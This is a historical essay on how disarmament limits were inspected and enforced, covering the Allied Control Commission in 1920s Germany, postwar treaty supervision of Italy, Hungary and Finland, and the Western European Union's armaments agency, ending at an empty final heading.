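Article 213 of the Versailles treaty allowed the League Council to investigate German compliance after the Control Commission left. At the peace conference, France had secured majority voting for such decisions. When Germany joined the League in September 1926 and gained a permanent Council seat, contemporaries joked that it would be a judge in its own case, but Germany could not block an investigation alone. The Daily Telegraph reassured its readers in February 1927 that France and its closest allies had a majority on the Council. But Burns and Urquidi found that no member ever asked for an inspection of Germany, so France never used that majority.

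## Inspection and punishment in Germany, 1920–1927

While the Allied governments argued over votes, their officers in the German districts had to find out what weapons Germany had, collect whatever the treaty did not allow, and watch the Germans destroy it. The treaty came into force on 10 January 1920 and gave Germany until 31 March to finish most of this, but the last inspectors did not leave until almost seven years after that deadline.

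### From declaration to destruction

Under Article 208, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, the German government first had to tell the Control Commission where it stored munitions, which guns stood in the fortresses it could keep, and where its arms factories were. Inspectors would then check this declaration on the spot. Article 205 let them go "to any point whatever in German territory" and "as often as they think desirable".

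The United States and Britain would not have accepted such visits at home. In February 1919 the French delegate Léon Bourgeois proposed that the League of Nations verify the armaments of all its members. According to Burns and Urquidi's study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Wilson answered that no nation would consent and that the American constitution forbade it. The conference's League commission rejected the proposal 12 to 3. Wilson thought ordinary intelligence gathering would be enough, since the Allies had known Germany's strength and plans before the war.

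After the check, Germany had to surrender its surplus weapons. It had two months to deliver them to places the Allies chose, where German workers broke them up while Allied officers watched.

The last step dealt with future production. Article 168, in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, allowed arms manufacture only in factories that the Allies had approved, and the Allies could restrict their number. Every other establishment that made, stored or designed weapons had to close within three months. The commission stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, the home of the Krupp works. According to Tanner, the German government objected that the right to visit as often as the commission liked did not include a right to stay, but Marshal Foch overruled the objection.

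Some of the rules did more than disarm Germany. They required it to disclose how it made every explosive and poison gas it had used or prepared in the war, and to hand over warship designs and details of its guns, torpedoes and wireless sets. Inspectors needed some of this information to recognise forbidden factories. But the victors had chemical and arms industries of their own, and they disclosed nothing in return.

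The victors also kept some of the equipment. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, they shared out most of the surrendered air material in September 1919, with 30 per cent each going to France and Britain, 15 each to the United States and Italy, and 5 each to Japan and Belgium. Germany got no credit towards reparations for equipment the victors absorbed into their own forces, unless they later sold it or put it to civilian use. It did get credit for war material the Allies converted and sold. These sales had raised 45 million gold marks by the end of 1922, more than the upkeep of all three commissions charged to the reparation accounts over their whole existence.

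### The scale of the work

Tanner counts 33,381 visits. The first took place on 15 September 1919, before the treaty was in force, because the German government had asked for trial inspections, hoping to shorten the process. By his figures, actual inspection took up 39½ months of a period of more than seven years, an average of about 28 visits a day during those months.

There are two sets of figures for what Germany gave up. Tanner quotes a New York Times report from May 1922. The U.S. State Department takes its totals from a speech by Hitler on 16 March 1935.

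| Item | Destroyed by May 1922 | Total given by Hitler in 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 5,855,000 | 6,007,000 |
| Machine guns | 104,000 | 130,558 |
| Artillery pieces and barrels | not given | 59,897 |
| Shells and mines | 35,700,000 | 38,750,000 |
| Grenades | 14,800,000 | 16,550,000 |
| Aircraft | 13,383 | 15,714 |
| Aircraft engines | 24,045 | 2,757 |

Hitler announced the return of conscription on the same day, so he had a strong motive to make German disarmament look complete. Still, his totals are not far above those from 1922. The exception is his figure for engines, which is far too low for so many aircraft and is probably missing a digit. If both sets are roughly right, by the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed between 80 and 97 per cent of each of the other items that have two figures in the table. The Allies spent most of the commission's remaining years arguing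 about what was left.

### A count without a starting figure

None of these totals shows how many weapons Germany still had. To work that out, the commission had to subtract the weapons destroyed and those Germany could keep from the number it owned at the armistice, and it never got a reliable figure for that number. The treaty took more than six months to come into force, mainly because the Allies were unsure what the Americans would do, and the German army demobilised in the meantime with nobody checking. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians. German officials said they had destroyed many others, which the inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove. The Allies were still demanding the armistice statistics in September 1922. They dropped the demand from their preliminary findings of January 1925, but that June they again demanded documents on weapons stocks.

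The treaty's failure to define "war material" caused the most trouble in the factories. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder. General Bingham of the armaments subcommission admitted that practically the same machines made sporting and military rifles. The commission's case-by-case rulings, which France largely controlled until 1923, closed many factories and added to unemployment. In 1922 the ambassadors made some concessions on cars, railway equipment, tools and clothing other than uniforms.

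Some rulings relied on a strained reading of the treaty. The naval inspectors found a firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer, and called this a breach of the ban on building or acquiring submarines. Burns and Urquidi consider the charge tenuous.

With no spending limit, Germany could also support its arms industry. In a January 1930 staff report on the German army, the British general George Milne noted that a close reading of the budget revealed large subsidies to arms manufacturers, but these were not in themselves a violation.

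### Obstruction and paid informers

German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors, and some of them deliberately delayed inspections. An officer might say that he needed permission from his superiors, or that a crowd would attack the inspectors. Sometimes he failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of the barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the naval inspectors complained that destruction was once more "almost at a standstill". At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns.

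Violence was rarer, though crowds stoned Allied vehicles in the Bavarian towns of Ingolstadt and Passau. Tanner puts these attacks in the autumn of 1924, but Burns and Urquidi, whom he cites, date them to 24 October and 22 November 1922. Tanner's date would wrongly place them during the general inspection of 1924, which passed with few serious incidents. Bingham called such incidents abnormal and praised both the Germans and the Allied officers for how smoothly the work ran.

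To get round official obstruction, the commission paid informers. Anyone who led inspectors to hidden weapons could receive up to 2.5 per cent of their value, with a maximum of 10,000 marks. The rewards came from funds that the German government advanced for the commission's allowances. Tanner repeats the commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it nearly perfect information. The number is hard to believe, because it amounts to one denunciation for every three of Germany's roughly 60 million inhabitants and some 600 for every inspection. Even a small fraction of that number would have been valuable to inspectors who had no reliable baseline, but paying informers probably made the inspectors less popular.

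### Work outside Germany

Article 205 opened "German territory" to inspectors, which gave the German army a reason to work elsewhere. Its officers made contact with Soviet representatives in 1921, perhaps earlier. On 15 March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers for production in the Soviet Union. Other projects included tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The Soviet Union wanted German technical knowledge, and the Germans wanted somewhere to test weapons and train soldiers to use them.

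Tanner dates the arrangements for these three sites to before the Rapallo treaty, the German-Soviet agreement of April 1922. Most of the actual work probably came after the treaty. Burns and Urquidi find that cooperation before 1923 was mainly administrative and organisational, and they place the talks about tanks later.

General Seeckt, the head of the army, wrote in September 1922 that "even the official knowledge of the German government must be entirely excluded" from these dealings. His secrecy helped ministers deny responsibility, but according to research that Burns and Urquidi cite, the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of what the army was doing, and some actively helped.

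The navy took a similar route in 1922, when it began subsidising a design office in The Hague that kept up with submarine technology. Whether this broke the treaty is debatable, because much of its language concerned what Germany made, imported or possessed. Burns and Urquidi think private firms could probably produce forbidden weapons abroad without violating it, even with military money. On that reading, even inspectors with unlimited access to Germany would have had no violation to report.

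### Bad faith or inability

After finding a breach, the Allies still had to agree on a response. At San Remo in April 1920, their leaders agreed that Germany was behind schedule but disagreed completely about why. Lloyd George and the Italian prime minister, Francesco Nitti, thought the German government meant well but had lost control of a country in turmoil. If they were right, it made sense to give Germany more time. The French prime minister, Alexandre Millerand, thought the Germans were lying, in which case more time would only help them hide weapons.

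The inspectors could not decide whether Germany was acting in good faith. Bingham wrote in mid-1920 that the only definite violation of the disarmament clauses he could point to was the manufacture of some 77 mm guns in Essen. The fortifications subcommission, under a French chairman, reported that the Germans obstructed it passively and gave way only under pressure. Foch asked the Allies to accuse Germany of "bad faith" in their official protocol, but Lloyd George had the words changed to "lack of goodwill". *The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* points out that the inspectors were trying to judge the good faith of people acting under duress.

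In July 1920, at Spa in Belgium, the Allies met German representatives for the first time since the peace. Seeckt asked for fifteen months to reduce the army to 100,000 men. Foch's committee wanted it done by 1 September, and wanted the Allies to occupy the Ruhr or another district if it was not. Lloyd George thought this deadline impossible and doubted that the public would support using force to impose it. He got it moved to 1 January 1921, on condition that Germany began at once to disarm its security police, civil guards and civilians. By 30 December even Foch's committee accepted that the army was down to 100,000.

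Germany had still not met other obligations, and in January 1921 the French wanted to threaten the Ruhr again. Lloyd George kept the threat out of the official note. The Allies agreed to leak it to the press instead, so that Germany would learn of it unofficially.

That compromise lasted only a few weeks. On 8 March Allied troops occupied Düsseldorf, Duisburg and the river port of Ruhrort because Germany had defaulted on reparations. On 5 May the Allies sent the London Ultimatum, which threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany met their demands on reparations and disarmament. Germany accepted. By August Foch's committee reported that Germany had destroyed the required weapons, closed or converted its military schools and abolished conscription. The factories, the police and the paramilitary groups remained problems. Tanner attributes much of this progress to the ultimatum, and the timing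 is consistent with his view, although Germany had already cut its army to the permitted size before the Allies sent it.

Germany could also see that full compliance might bring lighter supervision. In May 1922 a small Committee of Guarantee replaced the aeronautical commission, and it needed German permission for most inspections. On 29 September the Allies offered to replace the other two commissions in the same way if Germany reorganised the police, converted the remaining arms factories, surrendered surplus material, handed over the armistice statistics and passed adequate laws on conscription and the arms trade. The German government replied that it had done most of what the treaty required, so any further supervision should pass to the League.

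### The Ruhr occupation and the general inspection

The occupation of the Ruhr in January 1923, a penalty for unpaid reparations, also disrupted the inspections because Germany would no longer deal with French or Belgian officers. Inspectors made three visits that year without them, but then the British declined to continue without their colleagues, and the work stopped. By punishing a financial default, France had prevented the close supervision of the German army that it had insisted on for years.

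The Allies sped up German disarmament in 1921 by threatening to occupy the Ruhr, but disarmament stopped when French and Belgian troops moved in. Once the troops were there, Germany had less to lose by refusing to cooperate, and the Allies could not credibly threaten further occupation because Britain disapproved of the first.

Germany allowed two visits in January 1924, assuming they would be the last. The Allies insisted on many more, and in May they gave Germany thirty days to agree. After an election in France brought Édouard Herriot to power, he and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, promised that the inspectors would leave once Germany had met the five demands of 1922. On the last day, Germany agreed to a general inspection and said it expected this one to be final, but the Allies would not promise that.

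The inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925 and involved more than 2,000 visits. Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. This figure does not establish clear success, because it gives a forgotten store of rifles the same weight as a secret General Staff. The inspectors found that the army had rebuilt the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits, which would give it a reserve. Neither complaint had been among the five demands, most of which also remained unmet.

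### The delayed evacuation of the Rhineland

Allied troops had occupied the Rhineland since the war. Under the treaty, they were to leave in three stages over fifteen years, starting with the northern zone around Cologne on 10 January 1925. On 5 January, the Allies announced that they would stay because Germany had not disarmed.

This penalty required no new invasion and could end as soon as Germany complied. But the Allies had not yet said exactly what Germany had to do, since their note of 5 January gave six broad categories of default and promised the details later. The German government replied the next day that it could hardly correct unspecified faults. Many Germans suspected that France was using disarmament as a pretext for keeping the territory.

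The details took another five months, partly because the evidence was complicated and partly because the Allies disagreed about what to ask for. Britain was willing to leave once Germany had made enough progress. France wanted proof that Germany was both unable and unwilling to attack it, which inspectors could not provide. In their note of 5 June, the Allies listed thirteen violations, with several dozen specific charges, and warned that together these would let Germany rebuild a mass army. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuters summary of the commission's report, which accused the Germans of deception over hidden stocks of arms and the military training of young people.

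The June note also contained a promise to leave the Cologne zone once Germany had corrected the defaults. France now had a published list to work from and could no longer easily add a general demand for security. To that extent the inspection constrained France, although its findings had first given France a legal reason to stay.

Germany began to meet the Allies' conditions for evacuating the zone. In July it appointed a general to work with the commission, and on 20 October Krupp started demolishing its great gun works. Three days later the government sent the Allies lists of what it had done, what it would do by 15 November and what it found difficult. Foch's committee acknowledged "genuine efforts" and named three remaining disagreements, over the General Staff, the security police and secret military associations. The ambassadors decided in mid-November to evacuate the zone anyway.

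The penalty was not the only cause of this. In October Germany had also negotiated the Locarno agreements, in which Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. French troops had left the Ruhr by the end of August. Each side therefore had reasons besides disarmament to be accommodating.

The Allies still occupied German territory when they withdrew the inspectors. By January 1926 they had evacuated only the Cologne zone. French, British and Belgian soldiers remained further south, and the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930. Tanner mistakenly writes that they had all left by January 1926.

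### Why the commission left

During 1926 Germany made little progress on the three remaining disagreements, and inspectors found new breaches. Germany was modernising fortresses on its eastern border, including Königsberg and Küstrin. The treaty allowed it to keep these "in their existing state". German officials argued that this phrase referred to the fortresses' defensive strength, which modern artillery would reduce unless Germany improved the walls. By October the Allies were also complaining again about short-term recruits and arms exports.

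The British nevertheless wanted to end the commission's work, and on 10 November they proposed a minimum programme of demands. France kept demanding permanent League inspectors in the Rhineland, but Germany fiercely opposed this and Britain would not support it, and the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, dropped the idea. By 9 December the Allies and Germany had settled the disputes over the police, recruits and illegal associations. Two days later, with only the fortresses and arms exports unresolved, the governments announced that the commission would leave on 31 January 1927.

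In the same month the Manchester Guardian published allegations by German Social Democrats about the German army, including secret production of aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The allegations came up in the German parliament, and the Soviet Union confirmed them. The Allies did nothing. Tanner suggests that by then they feared an alliance between Germany and the Soviet Union more than German breaches of the treaty.

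TIME's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch had declared Germany fully disarmed. "That is not true," the magazine added, and Foch knew it better than anyone. TIME thought the Allies had sensibly accepted a "practical minimum" of disarmament that would keep France safe, because they could not hold a large republic to every word of the treaty for ever. General Morgan, the British inspector, was more critical and believed the Allies had given up the commission in exchange for Locarno.

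The two explanations are compatible. The remaining breaches were real, but none would have let Germany attack France in 1927, and the Allies valued German cooperation more than correcting violations at a few fortresses. The inspectors' findings therefore no longer determined how long inspection lasted.

### Article 213

At the peace conference, France had wanted permanent controls, while Britain and the United States had wanted temporary ones, partly because a standing inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with German membership of the League. They compromised on a temporary commission followed by Article 213, which obliged Germany, for as long as the treaty lasted, to assist any investigation the League Council considered necessary.

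On paper, Article 213 gave the League Council a broad power of inspection with no expiry date. But a government that wanted an inspection first had to raise its suspicions at the Council, with Germany present, and win a vote, whereas inspectors under Article 205 could decide for themselves to visit a factory the next morning. The League also had no resident officers touring German districts who might give a government grounds for suspicion. Requesting an inspection therefore meant openly accusing a fellow member, which helps explain why nobody requested one.

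The Allies tried to settle the fortress dispute outside this system. They wanted Germany to demolish 88 new works, Germany offered 20, and the two sides agreed on 28. Germany refused an inspection team because it looked like the old commission, but let individual Allied experts check the demolition, which they confirmed by mid-1927.

Foch's committee continued to work from Paris for some years, searching German newspapers and trade catalogues for violations. In 1928 it complained that a general had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised Black Forest, and that seaplanes had taken part in the navy's exercises. The British ambassador refused to sign protests, arguing that such matters now belonged to the League. France could therefore complain to the ambassadors, who would not act, or to the League Council, which nobody wanted to ask. In March 1931, the year it closed, the ambassadors'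 conference was still dissatisfied with German compliance on the size and organisation of the army and police, according to the U.S. State Department.

### Did inspection fail?

For a long time, historians told this mainly as a story of German cunning. John Wheeler-Bennett wrote in 1954 of Seeckt's "staggering success" in evading the treaty. In his 1946 book, Morgan compared the disarmament he had supervised with the rearmament that followed. He blamed the governments for withdrawing inspectors who had done their work and reported what they found.

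Richard Shuster, a historian who worked from British and French records, argued in 2006 that the inspections succeeded in reducing Germany's ability to threaten its neighbours, so its later rearmament does not prove that they were useless. Burns and Urquidi had come close to this view in 1968, when they found that no significant evasion between 1920 and 1927 escaped the inspectors, although they admitted that violators may not leave documents for historians to find.

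Their claim is too strong. They acknowledge that the Allies knew nothing of Germany's early work in the Soviet Union, which did not become public until 1926. They can call the inspectors' record complete only if they treat that work as legal or unimportant. Tanner says there were early signs of German-Soviet cooperation but inspectors could not find hard evidence. He considers the research and testing abroad more serious than the illegally trained soldiers, because it kept German designers from falling behind.

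It is harder to tell what the inspectors added to the limits. Burns and Urquidi conclude that military attachés and intelligence services later detected violations just as well as the inspectors had, and that Germany did not step up its evasions after the commission left. Wilson had expected something similar in 1919. Milne's 1930 report detailed eight kinds of violation and estimated that the army had trained about 7,000 men above its limit the previous year. Two years later the British attaché in Berlin described anti-tank guns that were largely genuine except for their wooden barrels, and which soldiers could have made usable within hours if someone had secretly stored real barrels.

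But by 1930 the hard physical work of disarmament was over. An attaché who could notice a dummy gun at an exercise could not have supervised the destruction of six million rifles or stationed officers in the Krupp works. Intelligence services also had seven years of the commission's reports to help them decide which firms and units to watch. The comparison suggests that inspection had become less necessary by 1927, not that it had been unnecessary in 1920.

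Michael Salewski's 1966 German study, from which Tanner takes many of his details about the inspections, concentrates on Germany, where they did the most political damage. Tanner thinks this damage outweighed any gain in security. Foreign officers in uniform could walk into any barracks, and Germans saw them as a daily reminder of defeat. Yet it is hard to separate anger at the inspectors from anger at the limits they enforced. Germany walked out of the disarmament conference over equal rights in 1932, five years after the officers had left.

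## Supervision after 1945: the Italian treaty and the Western European Union

The peace treaties of February 1947 limited the forces of Italy, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland, but they did not create another Control Commission. In September 1945 Britain had proposed a small inter-Allied military inspectorate for the Balkan countries, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that inspectors would restrict Romania's sovereignty and hurt its pride without helping the Allies. Mihály Fülöp, in Tanner's volume, adds that the Soviet Union also resisted strong enforcement machinery in the Italian treaty, which came first, because it would have set a precedent for the Balkans.

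The victors gave the job of supervision to diplomats already posted in the defeated countries' capitals. In Rome, a council of Allied ambassadors supervised the treaty, and their military attachés could inspect Italian sites. In Budapest, Bucharest and Sofia, the Soviet, American and British heads of mission were supposed to do the same. This arrangement was cheap, but each ambassador worked for his own government. If his attaché found a breach, the ambassador reported it home, and his government decided whether to object.

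### Twenty broken articles

According to Leopoldo Nuti, who wrote on enforcement for Tanner's volume, Italy at first chose "selective compliance" and bargained with the victors one at a time instead of asking them to revise the treaty. The treaty divided much of the Italian fleet among the victors. In October 1947 the United States gave up its share on condition that Italy scrap the ships, then tacitly let Italy keep all of them except one battleship and two submarines. Britain gave up its share more slowly. France renounced 24 of the 43 vessels allotted to it in July 1948. Two weeks later it let Italy keep 348 of the 977 fortifications near their common border, provided that French officers could inspect the demolition of the rest. The Soviet Union, Greece and Yugoslavia insisted on receiving their ships.

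In June 1948, nine months after the treaty came into force, the American embassy in Rome reviewed Italy's record and found it in breach of 20 of the 27 military articles. The treaty allowed Italy 200 tanks, but it had 463, although not all of them worked. Italy was also giving about 80,000 public security guards and 36,000 finance guards military training, which the treaty reserved for the army and the Carabinieri, and it held a great deal of surplus war material.

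The embassy divided the breaches into those that helped Italy resist enemies at home or abroad and those that came from carelessness, inefficiency, national pride or the government's need to look strong. It advised against enforcement because making Italy disband the security guards, for example, "would not be in the best interest of Western powers".

Unlike the inspectors of the 1920s, who had struggled to establish what Germany owned, Italy's supervisor had exact figures, including the number of tanks, and preferred the violation. This was consistent with earlier Allied policy. The Allies had been supplying the Italian army and air force since before the treaty existed. In a statement of June 1947 reproduced by the Truman Library (1947), President Truman had already said that some of the treaty's terms were "not in full accord with our desires" and that later changes should be possible.

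The ceilings, which the United States had helped to impose, eventually constrained it to a small extent. In April 1950 the National Security Council, which advises the president, called for a "liberal" interpretation of the treaty, because Italian forces would otherwise soon reach its limits. Italy was not eager to spend money on weapons, but Washington made economic aid conditional on rearmament, and Italian defence spending rose from 3.4 per cent of national product in 1949–50 to 5 per cent in 1951–52.

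The supervision did not last long. By the end of 1951 the United States, Britain and France had released Italy from its military obligations towards them. The Soviet Union had not, but when it vetoed Italy's application to the United Nations for the fifth time, Italy declared its obligations to Moscow void as well. Italy was able to end these obligations even though it had no vote on the body that supervised it.

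### The Soviet side of the line

East of the Iron Curtain the roles were reversed, and the Soviet Union blocked every American and British effort to make the three-power councils work. As a result, nobody could enforce the limits that Britain had sought largely to protect Greece. Fülöp traces the results through the Hungarian military archives. Hungary first broke the treaty in the autumn of 1948, when it bought 102 aircraft, exceeding its limit of 90. Its army passed the permitted 65,000 men in 1950 and reached 202,545 in 1952. By 1953 Hungary also had 59 bombers of a kind the treaty banned. Fülöp thinks Romania and Bulgaria probably followed the same course, though he documents only Hungary.

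Britain and the United States protested, and they held up the three countries' admission to the United Nations until 1955. They had no other means of pressure, and complaining about Hungarian tanks was awkward while they were arming Italy.

Finland lay between the two camps, and its supervisors were Britain and the Soviet Union. (The United States had never declared war on it.) Pauli Järvenpää's chapter in Tanner's volume describes how Finland took advantage of their disagreements. The treaty allowed 41,900 men in all three services. Britain took this to cover everyone with military training, which would have ruled out a reserve. The Soviet Union was more permissive, so Finland counted only the men in uniform at any one time and trained over a million reservists. It also kept its surplus weapons, enough for fifteen divisions, although the treaty clearly required it to hand them over or destroy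 them. Britain wanted them surrendered, partly because it feared the Finns might one day fight beside the Red Army and partly because it could use the weapons to equip its own allies. In early 1950 the British envoy in Helsinki reported that the Finns were interpreting the treaty "in the manner which suits them best".

The ban on missiles was harder to get round. In the early 1960s Finland argued that the drafters had meant long-range weapons like the German V-2, since short-range defensive missiles did not exist in 1947. Britain accepted this in October 1962, on condition that Finland bought about as many missiles from Britain as from the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union expected to sell Finland all its surface-to-air missiles. Finland avoided choosing by buying air-to-air missiles from the Soviet Union, anti-tank missiles from Britain and no surface-to-air missiles from anyone. Its cities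 went without missile defences for another fifteen years. In 1983 Finland obtained consent for modern sea mines in the same way, and again bought from both Britain and the Soviet Union.

The right to interpret the treaty's limits had become a way to sell weapons, a small-scale form of entrenchment that depended on the treaty staying in force. Finland never got the text changed, but in September 1990, with German unification imminent, it declared the military limits void, except for the ban on nuclear weapons. It informed London and Moscow without asking for their consent.

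Britain overlooked breaches in Italy, protested about them in Hungary and pressed Finland over rifles and trainer aircraft. The Soviet Union demanded the Italian warships it was due, encouraged Hungary to break its limits and showed no interest in enforcing Finland's. How strictly each supervisor applied the limits depended on which side it expected the restricted country to fight on. None of the councils stopped a victor from arming a country in its own sphere of influence.

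### A council with a German seat

West Germany's limits came out of the same rivalry, but its former enemies dealt with them differently. By 1950 they wanted German soldiers in NATO, which had been founded the year before. France would accept German soldiers but not a German army, so it proposed a European Defence Community, whose members would merge most of their forces and would need its permission to make almost any weapon. France would also have given up national control of most of its own forces, and in August 1954 the French National Assembly shelved the treaty.

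Britain then suggested bringing West Germany and Italy into the Brussels Treaty of 1948, even though Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed it partly as a precaution against renewed German aggression. Nine governments met in London in late September 1954, and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, declared there that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He also ruled out making long-range and guided missiles, some types of mine, larger warships and strategic bombers. The other governments wrote his declaration into a protocol, which came into force in May 1955 along with the treaty that turned the Brussels pact into the Western European Union.

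Dankward Gerhold, writing from a German perspective in Tanner's volume, calls the renunciation Germany's entrance fee to NATO. It covered only manufacture, so West Germany could still own most of these weapons. The allies could therefore control which ones it had through what they sold or gave it, and their arms industries had one less competitor.

West Germany sat on the Union's seven-member Council, which supervised the limits. The voting rules depended on the subject:

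- Raising the ceilings on members' forces required unanimity, either in the Council or in NATO.
- Relaxing the ban on German conventional weapons required a two-thirds majority of the Council, a German request, and a recommendation from NATO's supreme commander in Europe.
- Setting the nuclear stocks that a continental member could hold required a simple majority.

A two-thirds majority of the seven members was five votes, so West Germany needed four of the other six. France could have preserved a ban alone with a reverse veto, but under this rule it needed two partners. No vote could take place until the supreme commander had made his recommendation, and the holder of that post has always been an American officer. An American general could therefore prevent a vote on any German request, even though the United States did not belong to the Union.

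### How the agency checked

The treaty also set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments in Paris, with a staff of 52 from the member states. About twenty of them were technical experts, according to the historian Jenny Raflik in *Arms control*. The agency had to confirm that West Germany was not making the weapons it had renounced, and that no member exceeded the agreed level of weapons on the European mainland. Unlike the Control Commission, it inspected all member states, at least in principle.

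Each year's work began with a questionnaire, which every member answered as a baseline declaration. Governments had until about mid-April to state how many weapons of each controlled type their permitted forces needed, how many they had held on 1 January and where, what they expected to make or buy, and how many they would have by 31 December.

The staff then compared the answers with other evidence. NATO's annual review of members' forces gave the agency a second set of figures, and the United States and Canada supplied information on the military aid they had sent. Defence budgets were especially useful, since a government that had paid for a hundred tanks ought to be able to account for them, allowing for late deliveries. The staff also read trade journals and advertisements.

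Inspections tested whether the answers were reliable. The director normally gave a government at least five working days' notice. Under the regulations in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1960), the government could warn the depot or factory unless the director asked it not to. Three inspectors usually went. At a depot, they used the books to work back from current stocks to the figure for 1 January, then compared that with the figure in the questionnaire. They then counted the equipment but only sampled the ammunition because there was so much of it. At a factory, they compared output with orders and capacity. Output varied for innocent reasons, such as the price of raw materials, so one visit proved little. A former director, Admiral Cantù, thought the agency reached the accuracy it needed only by returning to the same plant over several years.

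From 1968 to 1973 the agency carried out about 70 inspections a year across the seven states. When the Control Commission was active, it made that many visits every two and a half days. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because the commission had millions of weapons to destroy and a government to outwit, while the agency mostly checked accounts that allies had already submitted to NATO.

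The agency was weakest where a government might have been hiding something. It could inspect only places on a list that the governments supplied. If the director suspected secret production elsewhere, he had to approach the national authorities and then, if necessary, the Council before he could order a visit. He could not order a test check or full inspection until the site was on the list. This fell well short of a *challenge inspection*, in which inspectors go at short notice to a place where they suspect a violation. Some of the agency's staff also disliked short notice. In 1975 its head of inspections complained that two French missile establishments had received less than 24 hours' warning, too little time to prepare their figures. *Armaments control*, a collection from CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, summarises his report.

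The agency needed a legal right to enter private factories, and their owners needed somewhere to appeal. The members signed a convention providing for both in December 1957, but two years later none had ratified it. By the time a minister answered a parliamentary question in the early 1960s, only Belgium, West Germany and Britain had done so, according to Hansard's *Western European Union armaments control*. France never ratified the convention, and it never took effect. The agency inspected factories anyway, on terms that the host governments would accept. After a trial round in French plants in 1958, it reported very friendly relations, which it attributed to having accepted the restrictions the French authorities imposed.

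### Who escaped control

The agency had no authority over forces or factories in Britain. The British had obtained this exemption in 1954 in return for a promise to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent. The promise was a real concession and gave France some assurance that it would not face a rearmed Germany alone. But in 1957 Britain decided to withdraw forces and rely more on nuclear weapons. Raflik writes that France then wanted the agency to watch for members falling below their minimum strength as well as exceeding their maximum. West Germany was causing no alarm, and it took until the end of 1963 to assemble the twelve divisions its allies had asked for.

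Britain also restricted access to its depots in continental Europe by arguing that they belonged to NATO. The treaty left inspection of forces under NATO command to NATO, though in practice officials from both organisations usually made the visits together. In 1962, however, the British argued that they had no legal duty to admit the agency to their nuclear stores on the continent.

Members had to report the forces they kept on the mainland for service overseas, but the Council accepted whatever level the government gave. The formal right to object had little practical value, which Gerhold illustrates by asking readers to imagine West Germany, in those early years, disputing the size of France's colonial forces. The exemption helped France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which had colonies, but not West Germany, which had none.

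The largest gap was French nuclear weapons. Under the protocol, the Council would set a limit on a member's stocks once "effective production" had begun on the mainland. France told the Council in February 1961 that this should not affect its new nuclear programme. It pointed out that the United States now kept large nuclear stocks in Europe outside the Union's control, so a limit would apply to only a fraction of the weapons on the continent. The argument was self-serving, but it had some merit, because Britain's bombs at home were exempt and America's were outside the treaty, so France was the only nuclear power the rule could bind.

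The other governments did not press the issue. Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the conditions for setting limits had not yet been met (Hansard, 1962). Later that year he explained that controls would begin after the government concerned had notified the Union that it was producing the weapons. In the same exchange, the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker asked whether this was not the kind of system that Britain had always told the Russians would be unsatisfactory (Hansard, 1962). The objection had merit, because a government could postpone inspection indefinitely by not declaring its production.

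The agency could hardly have controlled atomic weapons in any case, because it had no nuclear expert. It asked for one repeatedly. In 1959 France was the only member to call the appointment unnecessary, and the post was still unfilled when the agency reported on 1967. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1968) that the agency was not controlling any atomic weapons.

France did declare its Pluton units, which had short-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, from 1975 onwards. It allowed a check at a Pluton factory in 1977 and an inspection of an artillery regiment the next year, then refused an inspection of another regiment. The Agency for the Control of Armaments' *Considérations de l'ACA sur l'application du traité de Bruxelles* (1979) cited France's own statements in response. In 1961 France had said that it would not submit warheads to limits, but had accepted that the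 agency would know about the means of delivering them. Official French publications also described Pluton as a tactical weapon, so it fell outside the exemption that France claimed for strategic forces. The agency could only argue its case, warning that excluding Pluton would discriminate against the other members, whose similar equipment it inspected regularly.

Some French omissions were more ordinary. In 1957 inspectors found considerable differences between the French questionnaire and the records in French depots. In 1970 they noticed that France had not declared some Mirage fighters built for Israel, which an embargo had kept in the country. John Barnes (1966), in *Internal note from the British Foreign Office on seven 'sins'*, listed seven French offences against the Union. As a Foreign Office official, he was unlikely to list Britain's, but the agency's own papers show a similar pattern.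 The system was meant to reassure France about Germany, but disputes with France and Britain took up much of its time.

Germany's obligations also had a gap. Adenauer had renounced making nuclear weapons "in its territory", which left Germans free to help make them elsewhere, much as the German army of the 1920s had tested tanks in the Soviet Union. In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to cooperate on armaments, including nuclear ones, and in November they brought in Italy. The Union heard about it only afterwards. This time France, one of the supervising powers, had invited West Germany to work abroad, and according to Raflik, France wanted to keep control of the work. West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons, and it gave up the right to own them when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

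The result was a lasting difference in rank between West Germany, whose promise took effect at once, and France, whose corresponding obligation never did. It is less clear that the agency helped to maintain this difference, since without a nuclear expert it could offer little independent assurance that West Germany was not building a bomb. The difference probably lasted mainly because of the promise itself, NATO's presence in West Germany and the later treaty.

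### How the German limits rose and ended

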